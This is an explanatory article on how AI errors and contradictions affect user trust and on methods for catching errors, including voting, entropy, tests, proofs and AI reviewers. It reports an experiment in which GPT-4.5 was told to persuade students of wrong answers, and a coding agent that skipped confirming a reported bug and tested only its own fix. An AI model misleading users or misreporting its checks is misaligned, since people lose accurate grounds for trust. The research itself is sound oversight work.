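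Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, tested how contradictions in answers affected 604 people who used language models at most twice a week. They put contradictions into right and wrong answers equally often. People agreed with 85% of the consistent answers and 62% of the contradictory ones. The paper's appendix reports no reliable effect on accuracy, although a sentence in the main text says there was one.

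People's accuracy might not change when they agree with an AI less often. Suppose an AI gives 100 right and 100 wrong answers, and people's agreement with both kinds falls from 85% to 62%. At first, people are right 85 times by agreeing with right answers and 15 times by disagreeing with wrong ones. Afterwards, those counts are 62 and 38, so the total is still 100. If the AI were right 90% of the time, the same fall in agreement would lower people's accuracy from 78% to about 60%.

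In real use, contradictions are probably more common in wrong answers than in right ones, as they were in the ChatGPT explanations. People can also ask follow-up questions. In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, a participant noticed that ChatGPT had given two different years for Tesla's first car and reached the right answer after three more rounds of questions.

Links to sources helped participants tell right answers from wrong ones better than explanations did. When Kim and colleagues added links to answers that had no explanation, agreement with right answers rose from 67% to 73% and agreement with wrong ones fell from 78% to 68%. Adding an explanation instead of links raised agreement with both. Still, 61% of the participants never opened a link.

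### Several answers to one question

In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, then showed them one, two or three AI-written passages. Some passages gave the right answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany. People rated the AI's ability lower when the passages disagreed.

The table covers people whose first answer differed from the one that all or most of their passages gave.

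| Passages | Started wrong and switched to the right answer | Started right and kept the right answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One passage, or several that agreed | 36 of 38 | 1 of 19 |
| Three passages, one of which disagreed | 27 of 38 | 5 of 16 |

Disagreement made people more likely to keep their own answer, whether it was right or wrong. As a result, similar proportions of people avoided a wrong answer and missed a right one. These groups are small, so the exact shares are uncertain.

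Lee, Son and colleagues also report that disagreement improved people's understanding of the passages. Average comprehension scores were about the same with and without disagreement, and the improvement appeared only after the researchers adjusted for other differences, such as how many of the passages were right. It held for people who read two passages but not for those who read three, some of whom went with the majority.

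Not everyone sees disagreement between answers as a warning. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed 19 people one GPT-4 answer to a question and, separately, ten answers to the same question. They found no significant difference in trust, though a sample this small could easily miss one. One participant thought differing answers about who invented the light bulb showed the model was "really knowledgeable".

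### Paying to use a tool that makes mistakes

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 577 US adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written descriptions. The tool failed once, three times or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid money for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn $0.50 if it drew the right diagram.

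The computer drew a random price for each task. Anyone who had bid at least that price used the tool and paid the price, not their bid. Under this rule, people do best by bidding exactly what they think using the tool is worth. The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

If participants had expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration and had cared only about average winnings, they would have bid $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. Their actual bids were lower, especially after a single error, and fell by only 6 cents instead of 20. Part of the gap may have nothing to do with trust in the tool. Participants had to write their own descriptions and may have doubted they could do it well, and some people dislike gambling.

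Anthis and colleagues expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more than errors on hard ones, because a tool that fails at simple things seems less predictable. The average bid was $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. In the questionnaire, however, errors on easy diagrams lowered people's expectations of AI slightly more, so beliefs about AI can change without a measurable change in what people will pay to use it.

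### Algorithm aversion

The modest fall in bids contrasts with the algorithm aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues described in 2015, in which people stop using an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake and judge it more harshly than a human adviser who makes mistakes. As Anthis and colleagues explain, other researchers have found cases where people prefer an algorithm to human judgement. This preference depends partly on whether the task seems objective, whether people can override the algorithm, and whether somebody describes it as a novice or an expert. Much of this evidence comes from simpler tools, such as ones that recommend one of two options.

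*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared human advisers with GPT-5. People answered science and logic questions, then discussed five of them in text chats with an adviser and learned the right answer after each chat. In the fifth chat, the adviser always argued against the person's first answer.

People adopted GPT-5's answer 90% of the time if it had been right in all four earlier chats and 55% of the time if it had been right in two. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. A mixed record therefore reduced how often people followed the AI much more than how often they followed a person, as algorithm aversion would predict. Still, they followed the AI after two errors about as often as they followed a human who had made none.

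### Errors that nobody notices

A subtle error that goes unnoticed is more likely to increase people's trust in AI than to reduce it, because it makes the AI's record look better than it is.

Another experiment by Jones and colleagues comes close to testing this. About 200 psychology students each had five chats with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to argue for particular answers. It was either right in all of the first four chats or wrong in all four, and only some of the students learned the right answers. In the fifth chat, it argued for a wrong answer to a question that the student had answered correctly. The students' average confidence in those correct answers was 95%. The table shows how often GPT-4.5 changed the student's mind.

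| | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Students learned the right answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not learn them | 38% | 48% |

Students who knew about the AI's four errors were much harder to mislead than those who knew it had been right. When students didn't know the AI's record, the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. In an earlier version of the experiment without feedback, students rated the always-wrong AI as making more mistakes than the always-right one, but still followed each about 90% of the time.

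The AI in this experiment had instructions to persuade people, so it probably misled them more often than accidental errors would. The result about feedback doesn't depend on this difference, because someone who never learns which answers were wrong can't use them to judge the next one.

Jones and colleagues give several reasons why such feedback is rare outside the laboratory. People often ask an AI about things they don't know, which makes its errors hard for them to spot. The results of financial or career advice may take years to appear, and a failed job application could have many causes besides a bad cover letter. Some questions about history or politics never get a definite answer.

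### When an error surfaces later

Once someone finds a subtle error, it can lower trust, even in work the user has already accepted. Suppose a firm discovers, after a customer complains, that its billing function has been charging late fees a day early for six months. The firm has to refund the fees and question every other function that the same model wrote and the same reviewer approved.

The late discovery of a fault is evidence about the reviewer as well as the model. Suppose the reviewer has approved 20 functions without finding a fault. If one function in ten were faulty and the reviewer caught every fault, this clean record would happen only 12% of the time, so it would be fairly good evidence that the model has a lower fault rate. If the reviewer caught only one fault in five, the same record would happen 67% of the time and would be very weak evidence. Learning that the review missed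 a fault can therefore remove most of the firm's reason for trusting the other 19 functions.

The evidence on errors discovered long after people accepted the output comes from interviews, not from the experiments described here. In *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (Bouyzourn and Birch, 2025), a student named Ishaan said he had begun to trust ChatGPT for gathering information. He later looked up the references it had given him, found that they didn't exist, and decided he couldn't trust it "for more complex situations".

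### Too much trust, too little, and trust that fits the task

A user who hasn't discovered a model's errors will probably trust it too much. A genuinely good record can also lead to too much trust. In the experiment with the psychology students, the AI most often led students to change right answers to wrong ones when they knew it had been right four times. Their trust was reasonable given what they had seen, but too high for the fifth answer.

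Discovering an error can lead people to trust AI too little. If the firm with the faulty billing function stopped using AI for all its code, it would lose the benefit on jobs where a quick test reveals any mistake. The low bids after a single error in ten may be a mild case of this.

Ishaan's response fits the tasks better. He stopped relying on ChatGPT for references but still trusted it to correct grammar, where he could judge the result by reading it. Many developers likewise say they trust AI if they can easily verify its output. In Bouyzourn and Birch's survey of 115 students, trust also depended on the task. It was highest for coding and summarising, and among the lowest for producing citations.

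In the same survey, students who used ChatGPT more than once a week rated their trust at 3.4 out of 5, compared with 2.9 for the rest. People who trust a tool will use it more, and people who have found serious errors may have cut back, so this difference doesn't show that experience makes people trust AI. Students who said they understood how language models work trusted ChatGPT less than the others did.

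### Whether trust recovers

Little direct evidence exists on whether trust in generative AI recovers after an error. Anthis and colleagues cite research that tracked recovery after a system gave wrong multiple-choice advice, but they note that findings from simpler systems may not apply to current AI. Bouyzourn and Birch cite earlier work showing that trust in AI grows slowly and erodes quickly. Tom, a student they interviewed, came to trust ChatGPT more by checking its answers and finding them "accurate or close enough", though he still didn't fully trust it with important tasks.

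It can be reasonable for trust to recover slowly. A model that is wrong 1% of the time would still give 300 right answers in a row about 5% of the time, so a user would need to check about 300 answers and find no errors before being fairly confident that the error rate was below 1%. Finding even one error would mean checking many more.

A user who goes back to accepting answers because they look right may regain trust without any new evidence that the answers are correct. If the user gives up on the tool instead, they won't find out if a later version is better.

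### From short experiments to daily work

These experiments were short and their tasks were artificial. In the first study by Jones and colleagues, chats lasted 1.2 minutes on average. Lee, Son and colleagues used a single question, and most people finished the experiment in less than ten minutes. Participants often couldn't search the web and had little to lose from a wrong answer, whereas an accountant can consult the tax tables and may lose a client over a mistake.

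The AI was also much less accurate than people would normally accept at work. In the experiments on contradictions, it was wrong half the time, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people might react differently to an AI with fewer contradictions. People may watch for errors less carefully when errors are rare.

Contradictions are probably also harder to notice at work than in the study by Kim and colleagues, who kept each answer under 180 words. They warn that contradictions may have little effect in long or technical responses. In a 40-page report, for example, two conflicting figures could be 30 pages apart.

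Workers' expertise should partly protect them from an AI's wrong arguments. Across the first two experiments by Jones and colleagues, students felt very sure of their answers in the first chat. When the AI disagreed with them in that chat, it persuaded them 84% of the time if it was right and 57% if it was wrong. For the fifth chat, the researchers chose questions whose answers the students felt unsure of, and the AI was about as persuasive when it was wrong as when it was right. An experienced tax preparer may therefore resist a bad argument about a familiar rule but accept one about an unfamiliar rule.

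These effects are unlikely to be the same size in daily work, but feedback will probably still matter, because workers need to learn which outputs were wrong before they can adjust their trust. A programmer whose code fails a test gets this feedback within seconds, but a manager who relies on an AI summary of a contract may not discover an error in it until there is a dispute.

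## Ways to reduce variation and catch errors

Deterministic serving can make a model give the same answer whenever it gets the same prompt, but that answer may still be wrong. Other methods include comparing several answers to the same question, checking the output against something outside the model, having another AI review it, and making it easier for a person to read. These methods catch different errors, and some catch almost none of the errors that a careful reader would miss.

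### Majority voting

In majority voting, a program sends the same question to a model several times and keeps the answer that more than half of the runs give. If three answers are independent and each has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that at least two are right is

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

or about 90%. The first term is the chance that all three are right, and the second covers the three ways in which exactly two can be right. The gain depends on how often a single answer is right:

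| Chance that one answer is right | Right majority out of three | Right majority out of five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 90% | 94% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% |

The second row describes the imaginary tax model that is right seven times in ten. In the last row, the model is wrong more often than right, so a majority vote is less likely to be right than a single answer. The right answer could still be the most common one if the wrong answers all differ, but a misunderstanding shared across runs produces the same wrong answer each time. Voting would not correct the model that always answers $2,789, because all its answers agree.

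A model's average accuracy doesn't show how much voting will help. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each question right, taking the majority of three answers raises its accuracy to about 90%. If it always gets the same 80% of questions right and the rest wrong, voting leaves its accuracy at 80%. The strongest models in *Humanity's First Exam* were closer to the second case, so voting would help them little on similar questions.

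Taking a majority vote over three runs costs about three times as much as a single run, and it works only if a program can compare the answers. Comparing them is easy when they are figures or yes-or-no decisions. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), for example, used AI to separate the real and false warnings produced by a bug-finding program. The best method was right 93% to 94% of the time, and the study recommends such a vote because the model's decisions vary. But two drafts of a 40-page report won't match closely enough for a vote.

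### When every run starts from the same badly read file

Voting also fails when something goes wrong before the model starts to answer. In *Not as Sweet by Another Name*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave commercial AI services the same information in different file formats. In one case, a service running GPT-4o had to decide which of two patients needed care first. With the records in plain text, it noted a leg fracture and correctly gave both patients equal priority. But with the same records in a CSV file, which stores a table as comma-separated text, it gave one patient priority because of the patients' jobs.

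Zhang and colleagues tested four services on 1,000 cases in four formats, with the temperature at 0. On average, 41% of cases got different decisions in at least two formats. They then tried two remedies on half of the cases, which were medical exam questions and a set of healthcare records. A majority vote over three runs lowered the share of cases with conflicting decisions by 7 percentage points. Converting each file to the format that had worked best with that service lowered it by 44 points. With one service, voting on the exam questions increased the share by 4 points. The researchers explain that if the format leads the model into poor reasoning, more runs mostly reproduce that reasoning.

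The 44 points slightly overstate the benefit of conversion, because decisions can hardly differ between formats once every file is in the same format. Accuracy is a fairer measure, and it also rose sharply. OpenAI's service was right on 69.9% of the healthcare records as CSV files and 98.7% after conversion to Markdown, a plain text format with simple marks for headings and tables.

Converting a file costs almost nothing, but the best format varied between services. The researchers chose the format based on their own earlier results, so a firm would need to run a similar test on its own documents and repeat it when the service changes. The models were also old by late 2026, and newer ones may read tables better.

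### Disagreement as a warning

Instead of using repeated answers to choose a winner, a program can use disagreement between them as a sign that a person should check. A second model usually groups the answers by meaning first. In an example from *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025), "It's Paris" and "Paris, I think" belong to the same group. The program then calculates the semantic entropy, a measure of how widely the answers are spread over different meanings:

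SE = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of answers in group c, and the sum runs over all the groups. If all ten answers mean the same thing, the semantic entropy is 0. If seven give $2,792 and three give $2,789, it is 0.61 (using natural logarithms), and if the ten are split evenly among five figures, it is 1.61. A firm could send every answer with entropy above some threshold to a tax preparer. But the model that always gives the wrong answer of $2,789 scores 0, the same as the model that is always right.

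This method suits short factual questions. It requires generating several answers and comparing them. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes that drawing more samples to find more disagreement can make the results less stable.

In long answers, one false claim can also lead to others that the model repeats confidently. If a model gives the wrong hometown for a scientist, it may go on to name a school in that town, and other runs that continue from the same sentence may name the same school. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) used four small open models to compare the first false claim in a series with the false claims that came directly after it. The later claims were nearly four times as numerous, but their semantic entropy was about 30% lower. An entropy threshold that caught the first false claim could therefore miss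 most of the others.

Chakrabarti argues that no measure based only on a model's own probabilities can fully detect these errors. In an experiment on six models, a stronger model ran alongside each one and steered it away from tokens on which their probabilities differed unusually. In the best setting for each model, this removed 35% to 74% of the false claims in the rest of the answer. The method takes a lot of extra computation because the second model has to read every token, and it isn't available to someone who already uses the strongest model.

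### Tests, type checkers and proofs

Agreement between AI systems can be a poor substitute for testing a claim. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes how more than 80 AI agents, including some told to attack the claim, all agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a certain security flaw. A single test showed that the flaw didn't exist.

Once written, a test can run in seconds on every new version of the code, which is especially useful when a model writes different code each time. The March 31 test, for example, would catch the late-fee mistake however the model arranged the function, but it would miss the rounding mistake.

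Tests help only if somebody runs them. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, examined the code from an earlier study and found that one set of tests was written but never called. All 533 programs that were supposed to be correct had passed, and so had 252 buggy ones. When Farrag ran the tests, 507 of the 533 passed and none of the buggy programs did. A simple precaution is to run each new test on a program with a deliberate mistake and check that the test fails.

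A type checker reads code without running it and reports values of the wrong kind, such as text where the billing function needs a number. It can also catch many calls to library functions that don't exist. It takes little time and needs no expected answers. But it would accept both faulty versions of the billing function, since each uses dates and numbers in the right places.

A formal proof can cover every possible input. The programmer first writes the requirement as a mathematical statement, called a specification. For the billing function, it would state the late-fee rule for every possible price and payment date. A program called a proof checker then confirms each step of a proof that the code meets the specification. Neither faulty version could pass, even if nobody had thought of March 31 or an invoice for $49.99. Writing a complete specification and finding the proof takes work,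 so formal proof makes most sense for short, important pieces of code with exact rules.

### When the specification is wrong

Code can meet its specification and still not do what the user wanted. If the specification uses "fewer than 30 days" where the contract allows 30, a proof checker will accept a function that overcharges customers on day 30. The proof is valid, but someone still has to compare the specification with the contract.

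A model that turns an ordinary request into a formal specification can misread it the same way twice. Writing the second specification in a different formal language makes this less common, but most of the shared errors remain. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) compared pairs of AI-written specifications in which both were wrong. On one set of programming tasks, the two had the same wrong meaning 25% of the time when the model wrote both in one language, and 22% of the time when it used two. On another set, the figure fell from 10% to 6%.

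The same can happen when one model writes both the code and its tests. If it treats day 30 of "30 days to pay" as already late, it may write a function that charges the fee on March 31 and a test that checks for that fee, so the test will pass. Farrag found a similar case in a benchmark problem on finding the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. (The factorial of 4 is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or 24.) The problem's example gives 4 for an input of 5, although 24 isn't divisible by 5. The reference program made the same kind of mistake with an input of 7, and it passed every test.

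A model can still draft the tests if a person checks the expected answers against the contract. Checking five answers takes much less time than reading 500 lines of code.

### Comparing a report with its sources

Reports have no direct equivalent of tests, but a program can check whether each figure in a report appears in the source and whether the totals add up. This works better for some errors than for others. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) lists examples of errors that researchers planted in scientific papers. One error changed a "2.25×" speed-up to "2.5×" in one place but not in the results, so a program could find the mismatch by comparing the numbers. Another changed the claim that a method "performs comparably" to earlier ones to say that it "consistently surpasses" them, which a reader would have to understand the results to notice.

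Comparing a report with its source also misses whatever the report left out, and it can't help if the source is wrong or out of date. Links make the comparison quicker for a person, but in the experiments by Kim and colleagues, most participants who had links never opened one.

### AI reviewers from 2024 to 2025

An AI reviewer reads the request and the output, then gives a verdict or a list of problems. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an early AI reviewer that OpenAI trained to criticise code from ChatGPT. The researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code, so they knew what a good review should mention. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than contractors who reviewed the same code, even though the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece. It also reported bugs that didn't exist.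 Contractors who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer that didn't exist.

By late 2025, an AI reviewer was checking every code change at OpenAI. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, write that they deliberately let it miss some bugs to reduce false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. By their reasoning, a comment is worth making only if

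P(correct) × cost saved > cost of checking + P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose catching a bug saves an hour, checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 5. A comment with a 50% chance of being right saves 17.5 minutes on average, while one with a 15% chance loses about 5 minutes.

Developers changed their code in response to 53% of the reviewer's comments on human-written changes and 46% of its comments on changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The same underlying model wrote and reviewed the Codex changes. The reviewer also found a smaller share of the known bugs in Codex's code than in human code. Shared blind spots could explain both results, but the bugs in Codex's code may have been harder to find. The test also counted only bugs that someone had already noticed. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may come to treat a review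 with no comments as a guarantee.

Developers elsewhere were less receptive to AI comments. In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied CodeRabbit, a popular AI reviewer, in 239 open-source projects up to September 2025. Developers accepted 36% of the 31,073 comments they answered and rejected 56%, and the rest led to discussion. They rejected comments that were wrong, repeated something already known, went beyond the task or conflicted with the project's habits. But developers answered only about 9% of CodeRabbit's comments. Those who agree with a comment may fix the code without replying, so the true rejection rate could be lower.

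### How many errors current AI reviewers miss

Two studies from November 2026 differ widely on how often AI reviewers accept faulty code. Farrag had six current models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, review short Python and Java programs, and the models accepted only about 1% of the buggy ones. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) found that three Claude 5.5 models accepted between 45% and 78% of wrong patches.

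The difference probably comes mostly from the kinds of errors used. Farrag's buggy programs were short, and nearly all of them failed ordinary tests. Shen and colleagues chose wrong patches that agents had written for Django, a large framework for building websites, and that had already passed the usual tests. The errors in these patches are much closer to the subtle ones that human reviewers need help with. The table shows five of the nine combinations of model and effort setting (how much work the model does before it answers).

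| Reviewer and effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Average cost per review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, low | 43 | 2 | $0.002 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, high | 28 | 4 | $0.008 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 37 | 2 | $0.044 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 26 | 2 | $0.095 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, high | 25 | 2 | $0.120 |

These reviews cost very little compared with a person's time, and they help somewhat. If one patch in six is wrong, 83% of all patches are right, compared with 91% of the patches that Opus accepts at medium effort. Asking the same model again may add little, because when the researchers repeated 20 Opus reviews at high effort, none of the verdicts changed.

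The reviewers may also have been better than the table suggests. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the patch got wrong. And in 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the reviewer still described the defect. A developer who reads only the verdict would miss those warnings, so the comments on accepted changes are worth reading too.

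### False alarms and unnecessary fixes

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that AI reviewers often reject correct code. Farrag repeated this work with newer models. When these reviewers had to explain their verdict and propose a fix, they rejected 20% of the programs that the benchmarks labelled correct, compared with an average of 61% in the original results. Some of those programs turned out to have real bugs. With corrected labels, the rate was 6%, or 4% when the reviewers gave only a verdict.

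Even if a reviewer wrongly rejects only 6% of correct programs, most of its rejections can be false alarms. If one program in 100 has a bug, the reviewer will probably catch it, but it will also reject about six of the 99 correct programs. Around 85% of its rejections would then be wrong, and a developer might reasonably begin to ignore them.

The explanations are still useful because a developer can check them. When the reviewers correctly rejected a program, 93% of their proposed fixes passed its tests. When they rejected a program that the audit had labelled correct, 17.5% of their edits broke it or wouldn't run. Developers should therefore first confirm that the original code fails on the input the reviewer complains about. A coding agent that Farrag tested skipped this step in 168 of the 171 reviews in which it ran commands. It replaced the program with its own fix and ran only the fix.

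### Choosing a second reviewer

*The Specification as Quality Gate* argues that without an outside specification, an AI reviewer can only check the code against itself, and that a reviewer from the same model family as the AI that wrote the code is likely to share its blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) supports the second point, finding that different models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they come from the same developer or are highly accurate. A firm therefore can't assume that more accurate models will be more independent reviewers.

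In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested pairs of reviews on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. Two reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model from a third company, did no better alone than Claude. These results favour choosing a second reviewer more for its skill than for its independence. Even the mixed pair left more than 40% of the errors for a person to find.

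### Smaller changes and visible comparisons

The firm with the billing function could have fixed its deadline mistake by changing `<` to `<=`. Instead, it asked for the whole function again and got a new rounding mistake. In a targeted edit, the model returns only the lines it wants to change, and an ordinary program inserts them into the existing file. The other lines stay unchanged, which prevents the silent changes that models make when they rewrite whole documents. The reviewer can compare the old and new lines side by side.

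Comparing versions doesn't reveal errors that were already in the first one. It can also miss conflicts between an edit and the unchanged text. If an edit moves a contract's payment deadline from 30 days to 45, the comparison will show the new number but not the clause on page 12 that still imposes a fee after 30 days. Targeted edits are also of little use for reorganising a whole report. It may help to ask the AI to reorder the text first and reword it afterwards, so that a program can confirm that the first step changed only the order.

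Tools can also point reviewers to particular passages. CriticGPT attached each of its comments to a quotation from the code, so the contractors knew where to look. They often kept or deleted its comments but added their own less often. Pointing to passages makes checking quicker, but people may spend their time judging the AI's list and forget to look for problems that aren't on it.

### Highlighting possible errors

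MIT and the consulting firm Accenture tested highlighting in an experiment with 140 Accenture research professionals, a number that comes from Chakraborty (2024), in *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors*. Each participant wrote two executive summaries of company profiles and could use as much or as little of a ChatGPT draft as they liked. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* describes the three versions of the drafts, which the researchers assigned at random:

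- One group saw no highlights.
- A second group saw possible errors in orange, and a list in blue of things that the prompt had mentioned but ChatGPT had left out.
- A third group saw the same highlights, plus purple marks on text that matched the prompt or other sources and was therefore probably correct.

People without highlights missed 31% more errors in the first summary and 10% more in the second than people with error highlights. The effect was larger for omissions, of which people found 17% without highlights, 54% with orange and blue marks, and 48% when a third colour also marked text that was probably correct. People who saw all three colours took 43% longer on the first summary and 61% longer on the second, while those who saw only two had no statistically significant increase in time. Marking the probably correct text therefore slowed people down without any clear benefit.

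A program can produce a list like the blue one whenever the prompt states what the output must contain.

The experiment shows what good highlights can do, but people helped to place them. Accenture had not built an automatic version, which might choose them less well. Readers could easily assume that unmarked text is safe, but the article gives no separate results for the errors that the researchers left unmarked to test participants' attention. In all three groups, the finished summaries were still 60% to 80% identical to ChatGPT's text.

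The highlights made no real difference to whether people said they were more aware of the kinds of errors to look for. Gosline, one of the researchers, told Stackpole that this suggests overconfidence (*To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*). It could also mean that the highlights helped people with these drafts but didn't teach them much about finding errors in others. Trust in AI tools didn't change significantly either, so the highlights helped without putting people off using the tools.

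### Which remedies suit which work

The costs in the table are for one use, after any setting up.

| Remedy | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost | Best use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | Occasional wrong answers | Errors in most runs | Three or more runs | Short answers and decisions |
| Disagreement in meaning | Answers that vary | Confident, repeated errors | Several runs and comparisons | Factual questions |
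| Converting the file format | Misread tables and records | Errors with other causes | Testing formats in advance | Repeated work with files |
| Tests | Wrong results in chosen cases | Cases nobody chose | Working out right answers | Code |
| Type checker | Values of the wrong kind | Wrong rules and calculations | Very little | Code |
| Formal proof | Any departure from the specification | A wrong specification | Specialist work | Short, critical code |
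| Source comparison | Wrong figures and quotations | Omissions and bad sources | Finding the sources | Reports |
| AI reviewer | Many ordinary errors | About half of subtle ones, or more | Cents, plus false alarms | Code and drafts |
| Targeted edits | Unwanted changes | Errors already in the text | More rounds of editing | Code and reports |
| Highlighted passages | Marked errors and omissions | Unmarked errors | Reading time | Reports |

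For code, the best place to start is with tests whose expected answers were chosen independently, because they still work however often a model rewrites the program. Adding a type checker takes very little extra effort. An AI reviewer can then suggest cases the tests leave out, and a developer can turn each good suggestion into another test.

Reports need more human reading, but a firm can reduce it by asking for targeted edits, checking the figures automatically and listing any missing required points. The reader can then concentrate on whether the conclusions follow from the evidence, which these checks cannot confirm.

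For a one-off question with a short answer, asking the model two or three times is a quick way to check whether its answers vary. The user should look the answer up if the responses differ, or if a mistake would be serious even when they agree. For the tax question, opening the official table takes less time than setting up a vote, and it is the only remedy here that would correct the error of the model that always answers $2,789.
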